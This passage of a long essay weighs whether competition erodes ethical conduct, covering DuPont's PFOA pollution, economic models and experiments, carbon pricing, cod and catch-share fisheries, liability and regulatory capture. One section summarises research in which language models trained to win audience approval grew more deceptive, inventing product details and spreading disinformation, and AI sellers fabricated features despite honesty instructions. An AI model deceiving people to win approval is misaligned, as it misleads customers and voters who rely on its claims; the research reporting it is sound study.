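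The DuPont case shows that passing on costs can be profitable, but not that competition made DuPont do it. The managers thought replacing PFOA would put $100 million to $200 million of yearly profit at risk, while the incinerator would have cost $1 million a year to run. Teflon was a famous trademark, and Shapira and Zingales assume DuPont could charge its customers most of what the product was worth to them. A company in that position could have paid for the incinerator without falling behind its competitors.

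### Conscience and income

In *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, the economist Andrei Shleifer (2004) argues that competition spreads misconduct. He treats good conduct as something business owners pay for, and assumes they buy less of it when their incomes fall. If one workshop hires children because they are cheaper, it can lower its prices. Its rivals then earn less, so they become less willing to pay for adult workers. Those with no profit to spare must hire children or close.

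Shleifer uses bribery to show which kinds of misconduct competition should spread. An importer who bribes a customs officer to reduce the duty saves money and can undercut honest importers. Neither the importer nor the officer has any reason to report the other. But if the officer demands a bribe on top of the full duty, the importer pays more and has a reason to complain. Competition between importers therefore spreads bribes that reduce the duty, but not bribes added to it. Shleifer points out that added bribes are common anyway, perhaps because officials in some countries have to buy their jobs and need bribes to recover the money.

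His other examples are high executive pay, the manipulation of company earnings, and universities' commercial activities. In each case he thinks people blame greed for something that competition helped to spread. The argument is plausible, but the essay doesn't measure how much of the misconduct competition causes. The argument also implies that companies with large profits should behave better, but DuPont behaved badly despite its large profits.

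### When competition makes no difference

Dewatripont and Tirole (2023), in *The Morality of Markets*, reach a different conclusion. They show that under fairly broad conditions the strength of competition has no effect on how ethically companies behave. In their model a seller chooses both a price and an ethical standard, *a*, and picks the standard at which:

*αW*′(*a*) = *c*′(*a*) + *φ*′(*a*)

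Here *W*′ is the harm that a slightly higher standard prevents per unit sold, and *α* is the weight the seller gives that harm relative to profit. On the other side, *c*′ is the extra production cost per unit, and *φ*′ is what the higher standard costs each customer. Neither the number of rivals nor how easily customers can switch appears in the equation.

Suppose a clean process costs $2 more per unit and prevents $5 of harm to the neighbours per unit. If the owner cares half as much about a dollar of harm to the neighbours as about a dollar of profit, preventing the harm is worth $2.50 per unit to the owner, who therefore chooses the clean process. The owner makes the same choice whether the firm produces a hundred units or a million.

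When customers can switch easily, a seller who charges more for a clean product loses more of them. But strong competition also reduces the profit on each sale, so the seller loses less profit with each customer who leaves. In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, the two effects cancel exactly.

They cancel only if sellers can adjust their prices, care about harm in proportion to what they sell, and face ethical costs that rise in proportion to output. An incinerator that costs $1 million to build, however much the factory produces, doesn't meet the last condition. If competition halves the factory's sales, the building cost per unit doubles. The model also leaves out Shleifer's mechanism, because the owners in it give harm the same weight whether they are rich or poor.

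The result also fails when a scrupulous seller can't cover its costs. Suppose the clean product costs $10 to make, the dirty one costs $8, and competition has brought the price down to $9. A clean producer loses $1 on every unit, however much its owner cares about the neighbours. If customers don't mind bad conduct, or prefer its results, very strong competition forces every seller to behave as badly as the least scrupulous one. This part of the theory comes closest to Rönn's Darwinian demon.

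Fixed prices also cause problems. A doctor who can't lower the fee may compete by prescribing opioids to anyone who asks. Victor Bennett and three colleagues found a similar pattern in a 2013 study of 28 million American vehicle emissions tests. Testing stations with more competitors nearby passed more cars and were more likely to lose customers whose cars they failed. Passing more cars pleased drivers but exposed other people to more exhaust. The study is good evidence from a real market, though it comes from the conditions in which Dewatripont and Tirole expect competition to do harm.

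Charities and other non-profits are also vulnerable, because they can't cut prices below cost for long. Dewatripont and Tirole cite 2005 research that found competition from for-profit hospitals in America led non-profit ones to tie their managers' pay more closely to financial results.

### "Someone else will"

People who profit from harm often say that refusing would change nothing because someone else would take their place. An arms dealer, for example, may argue that a dictator would just buy the weapons from another dealer. If so, the dealer is right about the consequences, though many people would still think the sale wrong.

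The excuse is weaker for a factory. Suppose a clean factory sells 1,000 units a year and loses 300 of those sales to dirty rivals because it charges more. It still prevents the pollution that dirty production of the other 700 would have caused. The excuse is closest to the truth in an open fishery, as in Rönn's Baltic example.

Experiments suggest that the excuse influences people. In a 2020 study by Armin Falk and colleagues, people could take 10 euros and let a laboratory mouse die, or give up the money to save it. Many more people took the money when the mouse would live only if all eight members of a group gave it up than when one person's choice decided the outcome. According to Dewatripont and Tirole, Björn Bartling and Yagiz Özdemir found in 2023 that people use the excuse less when a strong social norm forbids the act.

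### Customers who pay for good conduct

A company can behave well without an unusually generous owner if other people share the cost. Customers may pay more for a clean product, employees may accept lower wages to work for a company they respect, and investors may accept lower returns. Dewatripont and Tirole show that these contributions add up. In the example of the $2 clean process that prevents $5 of harm, the company will choose the clean process if the weights that its owner, employees, investors and customers give to the harm total more than 0.4. If each group values a dollar of harm to the neighbours at 11 cents, the weights total 0.44, so the company will choose the clean process even though no single group would pay for it alone.

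When customers care about how firms behave and prices are fixed, stronger competition improves conduct, because behaving better is the only way left to attract customers. Dewatripont and Tirole also cite work by Philippe Aghion and colleagues, who found that competition pushes companies towards greener inventions when their customers care about the environment.

Customers can pay for good conduct only if they can recognise it. Someone buying a Teflon pan in 1990 had no way of knowing that making Teflon had polluted drinking water in West Virginia. Shleifer doubts that customers will pay enough even when they know, since most people want cheaper shoes and don't ask who made them.

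### Mice and third parties

The best-known experiment on markets and morals is *Morals and Markets* by Armin Falk and Nora Szech (2013). They used healthy mice that a laboratory no longer needed and would otherwise have killed. Some participants chose alone between saving a mouse and receiving 10 euros. Others took part in a market, where a buyer and a seller bargained over how to split 20 euros and the mouse died if they agreed.

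| Setting | Participants willing to let the mouse die for 10 euros or less |
|---|---|
| Choosing alone | 45.9% |
| One seller and one buyer | 72.2% of sellers |
| Several sellers and buyers | 75.9% of sellers |

These results provide little evidence about competition, though many people cite them as evidence that markets erode morals. Nearly all the change came from introducing a trading partner, when the seller had no competitors. Adding rival sellers and buyers raised the figure by less than four percentage points.

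Even the effect of trading is in doubt. Participants in the markets had several rounds to make a deal, while those choosing alone decided once. When Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Yagiz Özdemir repeated the experiment with additional conditions, they found that repetition, not trading, explained the decline.

In 2015 Bartling, Roberto Weber and Lan Yao published a study of a market where sellers could offer a cheap product that took money from a bystander or a more expensive one that didn't. In Switzerland many sellers offered the harmless product and many buyers paid extra for it. More competition among sellers did not reduce their concern for the bystanders. This fits Dewatripont and Tirole's result, since the sellers could set their own prices.

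The same study gives some support to critics of markets. The harmful product was more common among participants in China than in Switzerland, although the two groups showed similar concern for others outside the market. In both countries, buyers in the market showed less concern than people who made a comparable choice on their own.

With results this mixed, the choice of experiment matters a lot. For *Competition and moral behavior* (2023), Huber, Dreber and colleagues asked research teams to design tests of whether competition affects moral behaviour. They ran 45 of the 95 designs, chosen at random, online with about 18,000 participants. On average, competition made behaviour slightly worse, by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. In the mouse experiment, an effect of that size would have raised the share of people willing to let the mouse die from 46 per cent to at most 50, rather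 than to 76.

Results also varied between designs by much more than chance would explain, so even a well-run experiment may reflect its own rules more than the effects of competition. The average from 45 designs is better evidence than any single result, and it supports only a weak version of the claim that competition corrupts people.

But these experiments test only part of Rönn's argument. They measure whether people behave differently when they have to compete. None of the participants runs a company that can go bankrupt or buy up its rivals, so the experiments can't show whether a market shifts business towards the least scrupulous sellers, which could happen even if nobody's character changed.

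### Moloch's Bargain

An experiment with AI resembles selection more closely. In *Moloch's Bargain*, named after Scott Alexander's essay, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models to win over an audience with sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts about news stories. Each model wrote two versions of every item, and twenty simulated people, played by another AI model, chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained each model on its winning versions. In one variant, they also trained it to predict the audience's reasons.

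The procedure meets all three of Lewontin's conditions because the messages vary, the audience prefers some of them, and training passes on the features of the winners. The audience sees the messages but not the facts behind them, so it can't punish a false claim. In one example, the original model didn't mention what a watch case was made of, while a trained model described it as silicone, a detail that wasn't in the product description.

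El and Zou had another AI model check the messages for false or harmful content. They report that a 7.5 per cent gain in social media engagement came with 188.6 per cent more disinformation. They repeated the experiment with a second audience, which they described by age, income and education instead of personal biographies. The table gives the average change after training, relative to the untrained models.

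| | First audience | Second audience |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading claims in sales pitches | +29% | +18% |
| Populist language in campaign statements | +10% | +19% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | +25% | 0% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | +71% | +9% |
| Encouragement of harmful behaviour in social media posts | +22% | −6% |

Only the first two results held up well. The percentages also sound large partly because the starting numbers were low. One model's misleading sales pitches rose by 57 per cent, from about 9 to about 15 in a test of 1,024 products. The other model's social media posts contained less disinformation after training.

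Two of the three comparisons in the paper's summary combine results from different training runs. For example, the summary pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deception, but deception rose only 5.7 per cent in the run with that sales gain. The 14 per cent rise came from a run in which sales rose 5.9 per cent.

The gains in persuasion carried over to human buyers. In 925 comparisons between pitches from a trained and an untrained model, participants chose the trained model's 56 per cent of the time. But El and Zou acknowledge that real customers may know enough to penalise invented claims, so training on their choices might produce less deception.

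*Toolflation* (2026) reviews several later experiments, which suggest that much depends on the model. In one, AI sellers told to beat a rival invented product features even when they were also told to be honest. In another, the models had an incentive to lie but were not told to, and some deceived their customers while others almost never did. Competition for approval can therefore favour deception, but the outcome also depends on how developers trained the model and whether anyone checks its claims.

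### How large the unpaid costs are

In 2011 Nicholas Muller, Robert Mendelsohn and William Nordhaus estimated the damage each American industry's air pollution does to others and compared it with the industry's value added, which is its sales minus what it pays other businesses for materials and services. They put the damage from coal-fired power stations at 0.8 to 5.6 times value added. They estimated that damage exceeded value added in waste incineration, sewage treatment, stone quarrying, marinas and oil-fired power.

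In 2023, Michael Greenstone, Christian Leuz and Patricia Breuer made a similar estimate for carbon emissions, using data on nearly 15,000 listed companies worldwide. They priced the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide at $190 and found that the average company's emissions did damage equal to about 44 per cent of its operating profit. Energy, utilities, transport and materials caused nearly nine-tenths of the total damage.

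These figures show that unpaid costs are large and concentrated in a few industries, but not that competition causes them. Many American power stations belonged to utilities with a local monopoly, and local governments run most sewage works. Like DuPont, these operators could pass on costs without a competitor forcing them to.

### What buyers gain

Competition also passes savings on to customers. Adam Smith argued in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that a monopolist charges the highest price buyers will pay, while free competition brings the price down to the lowest sellers can accept and stay in business. Economists favour competition mainly for this reason, and the effect is the same whether firms save money by dumping waste or by using better machines.

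Suppose again that a clean product costs $10 to make and a dirty one costs $8, and that each dirty unit does $5 of harm to the neighbours. The first company to switch can keep the extra $2 as profit. Once its rivals follow, competition brings the price down to $8. The companies then earn no more than before, buyers are $2 better off and the neighbours $5 worse off, so society loses $3 on every unit. If the harm were only $1, society would gain $1 per unit.

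The companies in this example end up as well off as they started, so it is a Darwinian trap in the full sense only if their owners also live near the factory or depend on what it damages. The example is still a good reason to worry about competition, because the price falls by the same $2 however much the neighbours lose.

Shleifer is nevertheless optimistic about the long run. Competition makes societies richer, and he expects richer people to pay more for ethical conduct, both as customers and through government enforcement. That is plausible for child labour, which people can see and has become rare in rich countries. It is less convincing for harms that only the company knows about. DuPont, for example, released PFOA in the United States for six decades, even though the country was rich.

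## Taxes, quotas, property rights and liability

DuPont's managers could keep releasing PFOA because other people bore nearly all the harm. A government can tax a harmful activity, limit it, give the victims a right to stop it, or make the company pay for the damage afterwards. These measures can work even if no manager cares about the harm, because they change which way of doing business is more profitable.

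### A levy on overfishing

Suppose the two fishers' harbour charges a levy *t* each time a fisher overfishes. If *x* is the share of quota-keepers in the population, a quota-keeper still earns 3*x* on average, but an overfisher now earns 1 + 4*x* − *t*. The replicator equation gives:

rate of change of *x* = *x*(1 − *x*)(*t* − 1 − *x*)

If the levy is below 1, the last bracket is negative for every mix of fishers, and overfishers take over as before. If the levy is between 1 and 2, the quota-keepers' share moves towards *t* − 1 and settles there. If the levy is above 2, the bracket is always positive and overfishing dies out.

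| Levy | Quota-keepers in the long run | A fisher's earnings after the levy | Levy collected per fisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.2 | 20% | 0.6 | 0.96 |
| 1.5 | 50% | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 1.8 | 80% | 2.4 | 0.36 |
| Above 2 | 100% | 3 | 0 |

A low levy leaves the fishers poorer than no levy. Unless the harbour returns the money in equal shares, they gain only if the levy exceeds 4/3. Fishers who would gain from a high levy may therefore have good reason to oppose a low one.

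The harbour also has to catch the overfishers. If inspectors catch one in five, the fine has to be above 10 to deter overfishing as well as a levy of 2 that every overfisher pays. A fisher who earns 5 in a good season may be unable to pay that fine.

### Pigou's rule and Coase's reply

The standard rule, which the English economist Arthur Pigou gave in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), is to set such a levy equal to the harm done to others. In Hardin's pasture with ten herders, when a cow does damage of 3, the other nine herders bear 2.7 of it. A charge of 2.7 turns the owner's gain of 0.7 into a loss of 2, which equals the group's net loss.

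The same rule works on the product that costs $10 to make cleanly and $8 to make dirtily, with $5 of harm to the neighbours. A $5 tax raises the cost of the dirty product to $13, and a company that stays dirty loses its customers to cleaner rivals. If the harm were only $1, a $1 tax would raise the cost of the dirty product to $9, and companies would pay it and keep using the dirty method. On Pigou's reasoning they should, because preventing $1 of harm would cost $2. To set the tax, the government needs to know only the harm, not what it costs each company to avoid it.

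To tax a harm, a government has to know about it and be able to measure who causes it. No government could have taxed DuPont's PFOA in 1984, when only DuPont knew that the chemical was in the drinking water. The tax must also apply to every competitor, including foreign ones, which is why some governments add carbon charges at the border.

Ronald Coase, a British economist, replied in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that the people involved could sometimes settle the matter themselves. If the neighbours have a legal right to clean water, the company would have to pay them at least $5 a unit to pollute, so it spends $2 on the clean process instead. If the company has the right to pollute, the neighbours can pay it $3 a unit to stop, which leaves the company $1 better off and the neighbours $2 better off. The water ends up clean either way, and the legal right affects only who pays. A tax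 may also fall on the wrong party. If the neighbours could filter their water for $1 a unit, a $5 tax would still make the company spend $2 to prevent the pollution.

Coase's bargain needs clear, enforceable rights. It also requires finding everyone concerned, agreeing on a price and checking that people keep to the deal, and Coase himself thought this often cost too much. DuPont's $18.8 million incinerator would have cost the 70,000 people near the plant about $270 each, far less than the average harm of more than $5,000. But they didn't know about the PFOA, and if they had, raising the money would have been a public goods game in which each person gained by leaving the others to pay. In Picher, bargaining was impossible because children living there in 1990 could not have negotiated with a mine owner in 1920.

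Whether polluters pay or are paid also matters more in a competitive industry than between one factory and its neighbours. Paying polluters to stop makes polluting industries more profitable, which attracts more companies into them, while charging them for pollution has the opposite effect.

### What carbon prices have achieved

Carbon pricing is the largest test of Pigou's idea. Some governments tax each tonne of carbon emissions. Others issue a limited number of permits and let companies trade them, so a company pays for each tonne by buying a permit or by giving up the chance to sell one.

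In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of ex-post evaluations*, Döbbeling-Hildebrandt, Miersch and colleagues (2024) combined 80 studies of 21 carbon-pricing schemes. They found statistically significant cuts in 17 of them, ranging from 5 to 21 per cent of what emissions would otherwise have been. The average cut was 10.4 per cent, but it fell to 6.8 per cent when the researchers kept only the roughly 30 per cent of estimates with enough statistical power. The lower figure is probably better, because journals prefer to publish clear results.

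| Scheme | Average price per tonne during the studies | Estimated cut in emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Power stations in the north-eastern United States | $3 | 21% |
| Chinese regional pilot schemes | under $8 | 13.1% |
| British Columbia | $18 | 5.4% |
| European Union | $20 | 7.3% |

These cuts don't rise with the price. Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues suggest that emissions were cheaper to cut in China, and they note that the American scheme began around when shale gas became cheap. Over nine-tenths of the variation in prices was between schemes, so the data could hardly show what happens when one government raises its own price. Research on fuel, which is more informative about that, finds that a 1 per cent rise in price reduces consumption by 0.31 to 0.85 per cent in the long run.

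In the two-fisher game, a levy below 1 changes nobody's behaviour. A low carbon price still reduces some emissions, because companies' costs differ and some can make cuts cheaply. More expensive cuts need a higher price, and fewer than ten studies cover schemes with an average price above $30 a tonne.

Carbon pricing has spread quickly. In 2010, only 7 per cent of carbon dioxide emissions had a price, according to Our World in Data's *How much are people across the world paying for their carbon emissions*. The World Bank's *Direct carbon pricing covers nearly one third of global emissions* (2026) lists 87 policies, which cover just over 29 per cent of greenhouse gas emissions at an average price of nearly $21 a tonne. The average across all emissions, priced or not, is about $6 a tonne. Greenstone, Leuz and Breuer estimate the damage at $190 a tonne, so carbon prices are far below the level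 Pigou's rule requires.

### The cod quota

A tax sets the price of doing harm but leaves the amount of harm uncertain, while a quota sets the amount. In 1974 the economist Martin Weitzman showed that a quota is the better choice when going slightly over the limit does great damage. A quota therefore suits a fish stock close to collapse, but it protects the fish only if it is low enough.

Rönn calls the collapse of the Grand Banks cod a tragedy of the commons. The label fits the 1960s, when fleets from many countries fished there without limits. *The Northern Cod Crisis* (Emery 1992), a background paper for Canada's parliament, puts the catch at 800,000 tonnes in 1968, compared with about 250,000 a year in the century before 1950. Quotas began in 1973 but were too high to limit the catch. In 1976 the quota was 300,000 tonnes, and the boats caught 214,000.

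The label fits the 1980s badly, because by then one government could set a limit for nearly the whole stock. In 1977 Canada took control of the sea up to 200 nautical miles from its coast, and on average only 3 to 5 per cent of the cod were outside that line. Canada planned to take about 16 per cent of the fishable cod each year.

The plan failed partly because scientists overestimated the number of fish. Heritage Newfoundland and Labrador's *Cod Moratorium* explains that they judged the stock largely by how much the trawlers caught. Sonar and better nets kept catches high as the cod disappeared. A 1989 review found that the fisheries department had overestimated the stock by as much as 100 per cent. If the estimate was double the true stock, a plan to take 16 per cent of the fish would actually take 32 per cent.

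Politics also contributed to the collapse of Canada's cod stock. In January 1989 government scientists advised cutting the quota from 266,000 tonnes to 125,000. The minister chose 235,000, to "minimize job losses and maintain the stock close to its present size". Boats caught 253,000 tonnes that year, exceeding the quota because of foreign vessels fishing just outside the Canadian zone. The weight of spawning cod fell from 1.6 million tonnes in 1962 to about 400,000 in 1988 and at most 110,000 by 1992. Canada closed the fishery that July, which put about 30,000 people out of work, and kept it closed for 32 years.

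Mason's *The Newfoundland Cod Stock Collapse* compares these events with the theory of the commons and concludes that the collapse may not have been inevitable. That seems right, since after 1977 Canada owned the fish and had the power to protect them. It delayed cutting the catch because jobs would have been lost immediately, while the benefit was years away and uncertain.

### Catch shares

A quota for a whole fleet leaves the boats competing for it. Each skipper wants to fill the hold before the others use up the quota, so they all buy bigger engines and go out in bad weather. In some areas off Alaska, boats have caught the year's quota of halibut in under a week.

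Under catch shares, each fisher or group holds a fixed fraction of the total quota. Someone with 1 per cent of a 10,000-tonne quota may catch 100 tonnes at any time in the season, and can usually sell or lease the right. In *Slowing the race to fish* (2017), Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith tested whether this slows the race by comparing 39 American fisheries with similar ones that had no catch shares. Seasons grew longer on average, though a few grew shorter, mostly for less valuable species that boats catch together with others. In New England, the cod season lengthened while the haddock season shrank, according to Birkenbach's dissertation, *More Value From the Same Fish* (2018).

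Ending the race to fish saves money and probably lives, but it doesn't necessarily protect fish stocks. The best-known evidence comes from *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?*, in which Costello, Gaines and Lynham (2008) studied 11,135 fisheries between 1950 and 2003. They counted a fishery as collapsed if its catch fell below a tenth of its past maximum. By that measure, about 27 per cent of the world's fisheries had collapsed by 2003, but the rate was only about half that among the 121 with tradable shares. They calculated that if all fisheries had adopted such shares in 1970, 9 per cent would have collapsed by 2003.

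That calculation assumes that the shares caused the difference. Governments may have introduced them where the fish were already doing well, or where officials were competent enough to enforce any rule. Isaksen and Richter (2018), in *Tragedy, property rights, and the commons*, found that fisheries with and without property rights had followed different trends before the rights were introduced. They allowed for this in several ways, including checking whether a country also used quotas for things like forests, water and pollution, as a sign that it favoured such schemes in general. Property rights still reduced the probability of collapse by 7 to 8 per cent. The benefit took about ten years to appear and was greater where owners could trade their quotas and the law protected ownership well.

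Both results rely mainly on catch data, because few countries measure their fish stocks. Studies that use direct estimates of stock size have mostly found no clear effect on it. *Effects of Management Tactics on Meeting Conservation Objectives*, a study of bottom-dwelling fish off western North America, found that fleets with only an overall limit also generally met their targets, provided the limit followed scientific advice and was enforced. So the overall limit matters more than how a government divides it.

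If a holder of 1 per cent of the fishing quota lands a tonne illegally, she keeps all the profit and bears 1 per cent of the damage to the stock. She has the same reason to cheat as she would without a share, so inspectors are still necessary. But if the government proposes a smaller quota for everyone, she bears 1 per cent of the cost and receives 1 per cent of the later gain, so she should support the cut whenever it is good for the fleet as a whole. A skipper without a share can't count on that gain, because rivals may take the extra fish.

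Catch shares also leave some people worse off. Mongabay's *Protecting fish and fishers* (2017) reports that after New England introduced them, the number of boats fishing for cod and similar species fell from 601 to 450, and a fifth of the businesses took about 85 per cent of the earnings. When owners sell their shares, their crews get none of the money. Governments usually base the first allocation on past catches, which rewards those who fished hardest when restraint was most needed. Alaska limits how much of its halibut quota one person may own and, with few exceptions, bars companies from buying it. Even so, a share cost about $60 per pound of fish in 2017, too much for many young people in coastal towns.

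### Ostrom's commons

Hardin thought a commons needed either private owners or a government in charge. The American political scientist Elinor Ostrom described many that had neither in *Governing the Commons* (1990). In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade villagers to send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. At Alanya in Turkey, about a hundred fishers listed the good fishing spots and drew lots for them each September. Each boat then moved one spot along every day, so everyone had a turn at the best ones.

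Eight features were common among the arrangements that lasted:

1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and those who benefit more contribute more.
3. Most of the users can take part in changing the rules.
4. The people who monitor the resource are users or answer to them.
5. Penalties start small and increase with repeated or serious offences.
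6. Users have a cheap and quick way to settle disputes.
7. The government lets them make their own rules.
8. In large systems, small groups run local matters inside bigger organisations.

Michael Cox and two colleagues reviewed 91 later studies in 2010 and found good support for these principles. The principles may also help with the problem David Sloan Wilson raised, that people who punish cheats fall behind those who leave the job to others, by giving enforcers something to gain. In Alanya, a fisher whose turn it is at a good spot loses that day's catch if somebody else is there, so he has his own reason to object. In Törbel, the official who fined villagers for extra cows kept half the money.

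The Newfoundland cod fishery broke the third principle. Inshore fishers reported in the 1980s that the cod were getting smaller and fewer, but the department's scientists disregarded these reports and relied on information from the trawlers.

The principles seem harder to apply among millions of strangers. The villagers Ostrom studied could count their neighbours' cows and keep outsiders away, but nobody can shut a polluter out of the atmosphere. Small groups inside larger ones can help up to a point. In southern California, hundreds of water companies, cities and businesses agreed to limit how much groundwater they pumped, but they relied on courts to make the agreement binding and on an official to measure the pumping. Ostrom later argued that cities, regions and countries should all act on climate change without waiting for a single world treaty. This may help, but a city that cuts its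 emissions still receives only a tiny part of the benefit.

We also can't infer from her cases how often users succeed, because arrangements that have lasted for centuries are easier to find than ones that failed within a few years. She did study some failures, and she claimed only that users can avoid the ruin Hardin predicted.

### Companies that can't pay

Taxes and quotas apply before the damage happens, whereas liability law lets victims sue afterwards, so no official has to estimate the harm in advance. In theory, a company that expects to pay for all the harm it causes will take as much care as it would under a correctly set Pigouvian tax.

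In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the American legal economist Steven Shavell analysed what happens when a company can't pay for the harm it causes. Suppose a chemical plant has a 10 per cent chance of an accident that would do $100 million of damage, and a $2 million safety system would halve that chance. The system would reduce the expected damage by $5 million, so it is well worth buying.

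A company worth $100 million or more will buy the system. A company worth $30 million can't lose more than $30 million, however bad the accident, so the system saves it only $1.5 million (5 per cent of $30 million), and the company won't buy it. In this example, neither will any other company worth less than $40 million. Competition makes matters worse, because the small company has lower costs and can undercut a large one that bought the system.

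The result depends partly on the legal rule. If courts make a company pay only when it was careless, buying the system removes all its liability. The $30 million company then avoids an expected loss of $3 million by spending $2 million, and only companies worth less than $20 million don't buy it. Shavell also showed that a company with too few assets will take on too much dangerous work, because it doesn't expect to pay for all the harm.

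Large companies can limit their liability by putting dangerous plants into subsidiaries. In 1998 the US Supreme Court made it harder to hold a parent company liable for a subsidiary's pollution. Pat Akey and Ian Appel found in a 2021 study that subsidiaries' toxic emissions then rose by 5 to 9 per cent.

One remedy is to require companies to insure against the full damage they could cause. A fair premium for the chemical plant would be $10 million without the safety system and $5 million with it, so even the smallest company would save $5 million by spending $2 million. This works only if the insurer can check that the system is installed and working. If it can't, it has to charge everyone the same, and a fully insured company gains nothing from being careful. Compulsory insurance could then make accidents more likely, because even a company with substantial assets to lose would no longer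 have a financial reason to prevent them.

Judson Boomhower's *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019) examines what happened when Texas made oil and gas producers buy insurance for the cost of cleaning up their wells. It reports that about 6 per cent of producers, most of them small, left the industry almost at once, and that water pollution and other environmental problems fell sharply. Some of the producers that left had apparently stayed in business only because they could go bankrupt instead of cleaning up. This is unusually direct evidence that a rule can change which companies survive.

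Insurance works less well for harm that nobody expects. An insurer in 1984 could not have charged DuPont for the risk of diseases that researchers linked to PFOA decades later. Insurance also does not remove the delay that made DuPont's settlements so cheap.

### Who writes the rules

The most serious objection to all these tools is that companies also compete by influencing the rules. A company can profit from getting a tax lowered or a quota raised, just as it can from finding a cheaper way to produce. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually come to control the agencies that regulate them, a problem economists call regulatory capture.

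The reason is another public goods game. Imagine a rule that would cost ten companies $10 million each and save ten million people $20 each. The rule is worth having because it would save $200 million and cost $100 million. But each company could sensibly spend millions of dollars to stop it, while nobody would spend more than $20 to support it. The companies can also organise more easily because there are only ten of them.

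Costello, Gaines and Lynham point out that the race to fish leads fishers to lobby for ever larger quotas. In Canada in the early 1980s, according to an account that Emery quotes, fish processors seemed to have persuaded several government departments that the industry's trouble came partly from too much regulation. When an expert panel called for deeper cuts in 1990, the minister accepted most of its advice but refused a further cut that year and rejected its proposal for a new board to manage the fishery.

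Something similar seems to have happened when Canada reopened the cod fishery in 2024. Officials had advised the minister to keep it closed (National Fisherman, *Minister ignored DFO advice by opening cod fishery*), but her political advisers wrote that reopening would be "politically a victory". In June 2026 the government declared the cod healthy and raised the quota from 38,000 tonnes to 59,000 (Government of Canada, *Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent*, 2026).

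Critics say the cod's official status improved more because the standard changed than because the stock grew. A campaign leaflet, *Moving the Benchmark Won't Rebuild Northern Cod*, puts the spawning stock at about 540,000 tonnes, which is below the old threshold for a critical condition of around 790,000. The department lowered the threshold after its scientists revised their model with three more decades of data and new information on the small fish that cod eat, which may be a real improvement in the science. *In cod we trust* (Forward, 2026) cites Tyler Eddy, a fisheries scientist in Newfoundland, who says boats now take only 5 to 7 per cent of the stock a year, though the government's own figure is 12 per cent. The 2024 decision is better evidence of political pressure, because the minister overruled her own officials.

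Such pressure also comes from the public. Fishing towns wanted the cod jobs, and voters can turn against a tax without any help from industry. Australia repealed its carbon tax in 2014, two years after introducing it. Canada ended its charge on fuels in April 2025, although it had paid most of the money back to households, which suggests that refunds may not be enough to make a levy popular. H2 Bulletin's *Global carbon pricing revenues top US$107bn as ETS markets strengthen* attributes a 20 per cent fall in global carbon tax revenue largely to Canada's decision.

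Stigler's argument explains why rules are weaker than they should be, but captured rules can still be better than none. Industry fought carbon prices nearly everywhere and kept most of them low, yet the prices reduced emissions in at least 17 of the 21 schemes that Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues examined.

A well-designed rule can also change what companies lobby for. Someone who owns a lasting share of the catch has an asset that loses value if the fish disappear. Isaksen and Richter describe work by Costello and Corbett Grainger, who argue that such owners have a reason to lobby for lower quotas. The two found that tradable shares helped overfished stocks and made no difference to healthy ones, as one would expect if owners push for cuts where they are needed. An owner who leases out the quota and never fishes, or a fisher who plans to sell next year, may care less about the stock's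 future.

This works less well for pollution. A fishing company can gain from a stricter limit because it owns part of the future catch. A stricter limit usually only costs a chemical company money, because the company doesn't profit from its neighbours' better health. The exception is a company that already holds more pollution permits than it needs, because a stricter limit makes the spare ones worth more.

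## Reputation, disclosure and investor pressure

Industry can weaken a tax or a quota in one country, and no government can impose one on the whole world. Rönn doesn't want a world government that could, because a state strong enough to prevent every catastrophe might also watch and control everyone. He would rather use reputation, which in Nowak's model can sustain cooperation if enough people know how others have behaved. His "reputational market" would score organisations by their expected effect on what people value, and anyone who dealt with a low scorer would lose reputation too.

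### How the market would work

Participants first fill in surveys about what they value for its own sake, and they propose ways to measure it. Someone who values freedom might choose Freedom House's index. Rönn wants several measures for each value, so that a company can't look good by manipulating one of them. The survey answers determine how much weight each outcome gets.

Traders then bet on how much each organisation will affect those outcomes. Rönn's example is an imaginary oil company called BigOil. Traders expect it to emit 0.3 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025 and to cost people 1,053 years of healthy life through pollution. If a million tonnes of carbon has a weight of 5 per cent and a thousand years of healthy life a weight of 10 per cent, the score is:

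0.3 × 0.05 + 1.053 × 0.1 = 0.1203

This number measures harm, so higher is worse, although Rönn elsewhere gives bad companies low scores. It also grows with company size. If BigOil split into two halves, each would have half the harm score, but the public would be no better off. A fair comparison would have to divide the harm by something like the amount of oil sold.

The idea comes from Robin Hanson's *Futarchy*, which proposes a form of government in which people would "vote on values, but bet on beliefs". Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare. Traders would bet on its value if a proposed law passes and, separately, on its value if the law fails. The market would cancel the bets whose condition wasn't met. The law would pass if traders clearly expected higher welfare with it than without it. Hanson's markets would determine what a government does, whereas Rönn's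 would publish scores that have an effect only if suppliers, investors and workers act on them.

### Settling the forecasts

A bet needs an outcome that somebody can check. On The Jim Rutt Show, Rutt asked how anyone could prove that OpenAI's software had contributed to a terrorist attack, when the attackers might also have used another company's. Rönn replied that the police might find the conversations on a seized computer, and accepted that the markets would have to develop standards of proof over time. He likes the proposal partly because no central authority decides what is true, but somebody would have to apply those standards, and a judge who rules on which company caused a death would have much of that authority. Companies would have a strong reason to lobby the judge.

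Companies also own most of the evidence. Rönn would let traders vote on the information they most want to see. A company that published it would get a temporary boost to its score, and one that kept it secret would face a penalty that grew as the settlement date approached. Rutt suggested a second bet on whether the company would publish enough to settle the first one, with bets on the first refunded if it didn't. The penalty would have to be large, because a company with something terrible to hide will stay silent if the penalty would hurt it less than disclosure.

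This works only for questions that outsiders know to ask. Hardly anyone outside DuPont could have asked about PFOA in 1984. A prediction market might have helped by letting one of DuPont's scientists profit from betting on illness near the plant. But somebody would first have had to open such a market, and the scientist might have waited decades to be paid.

### Bets on the distant future

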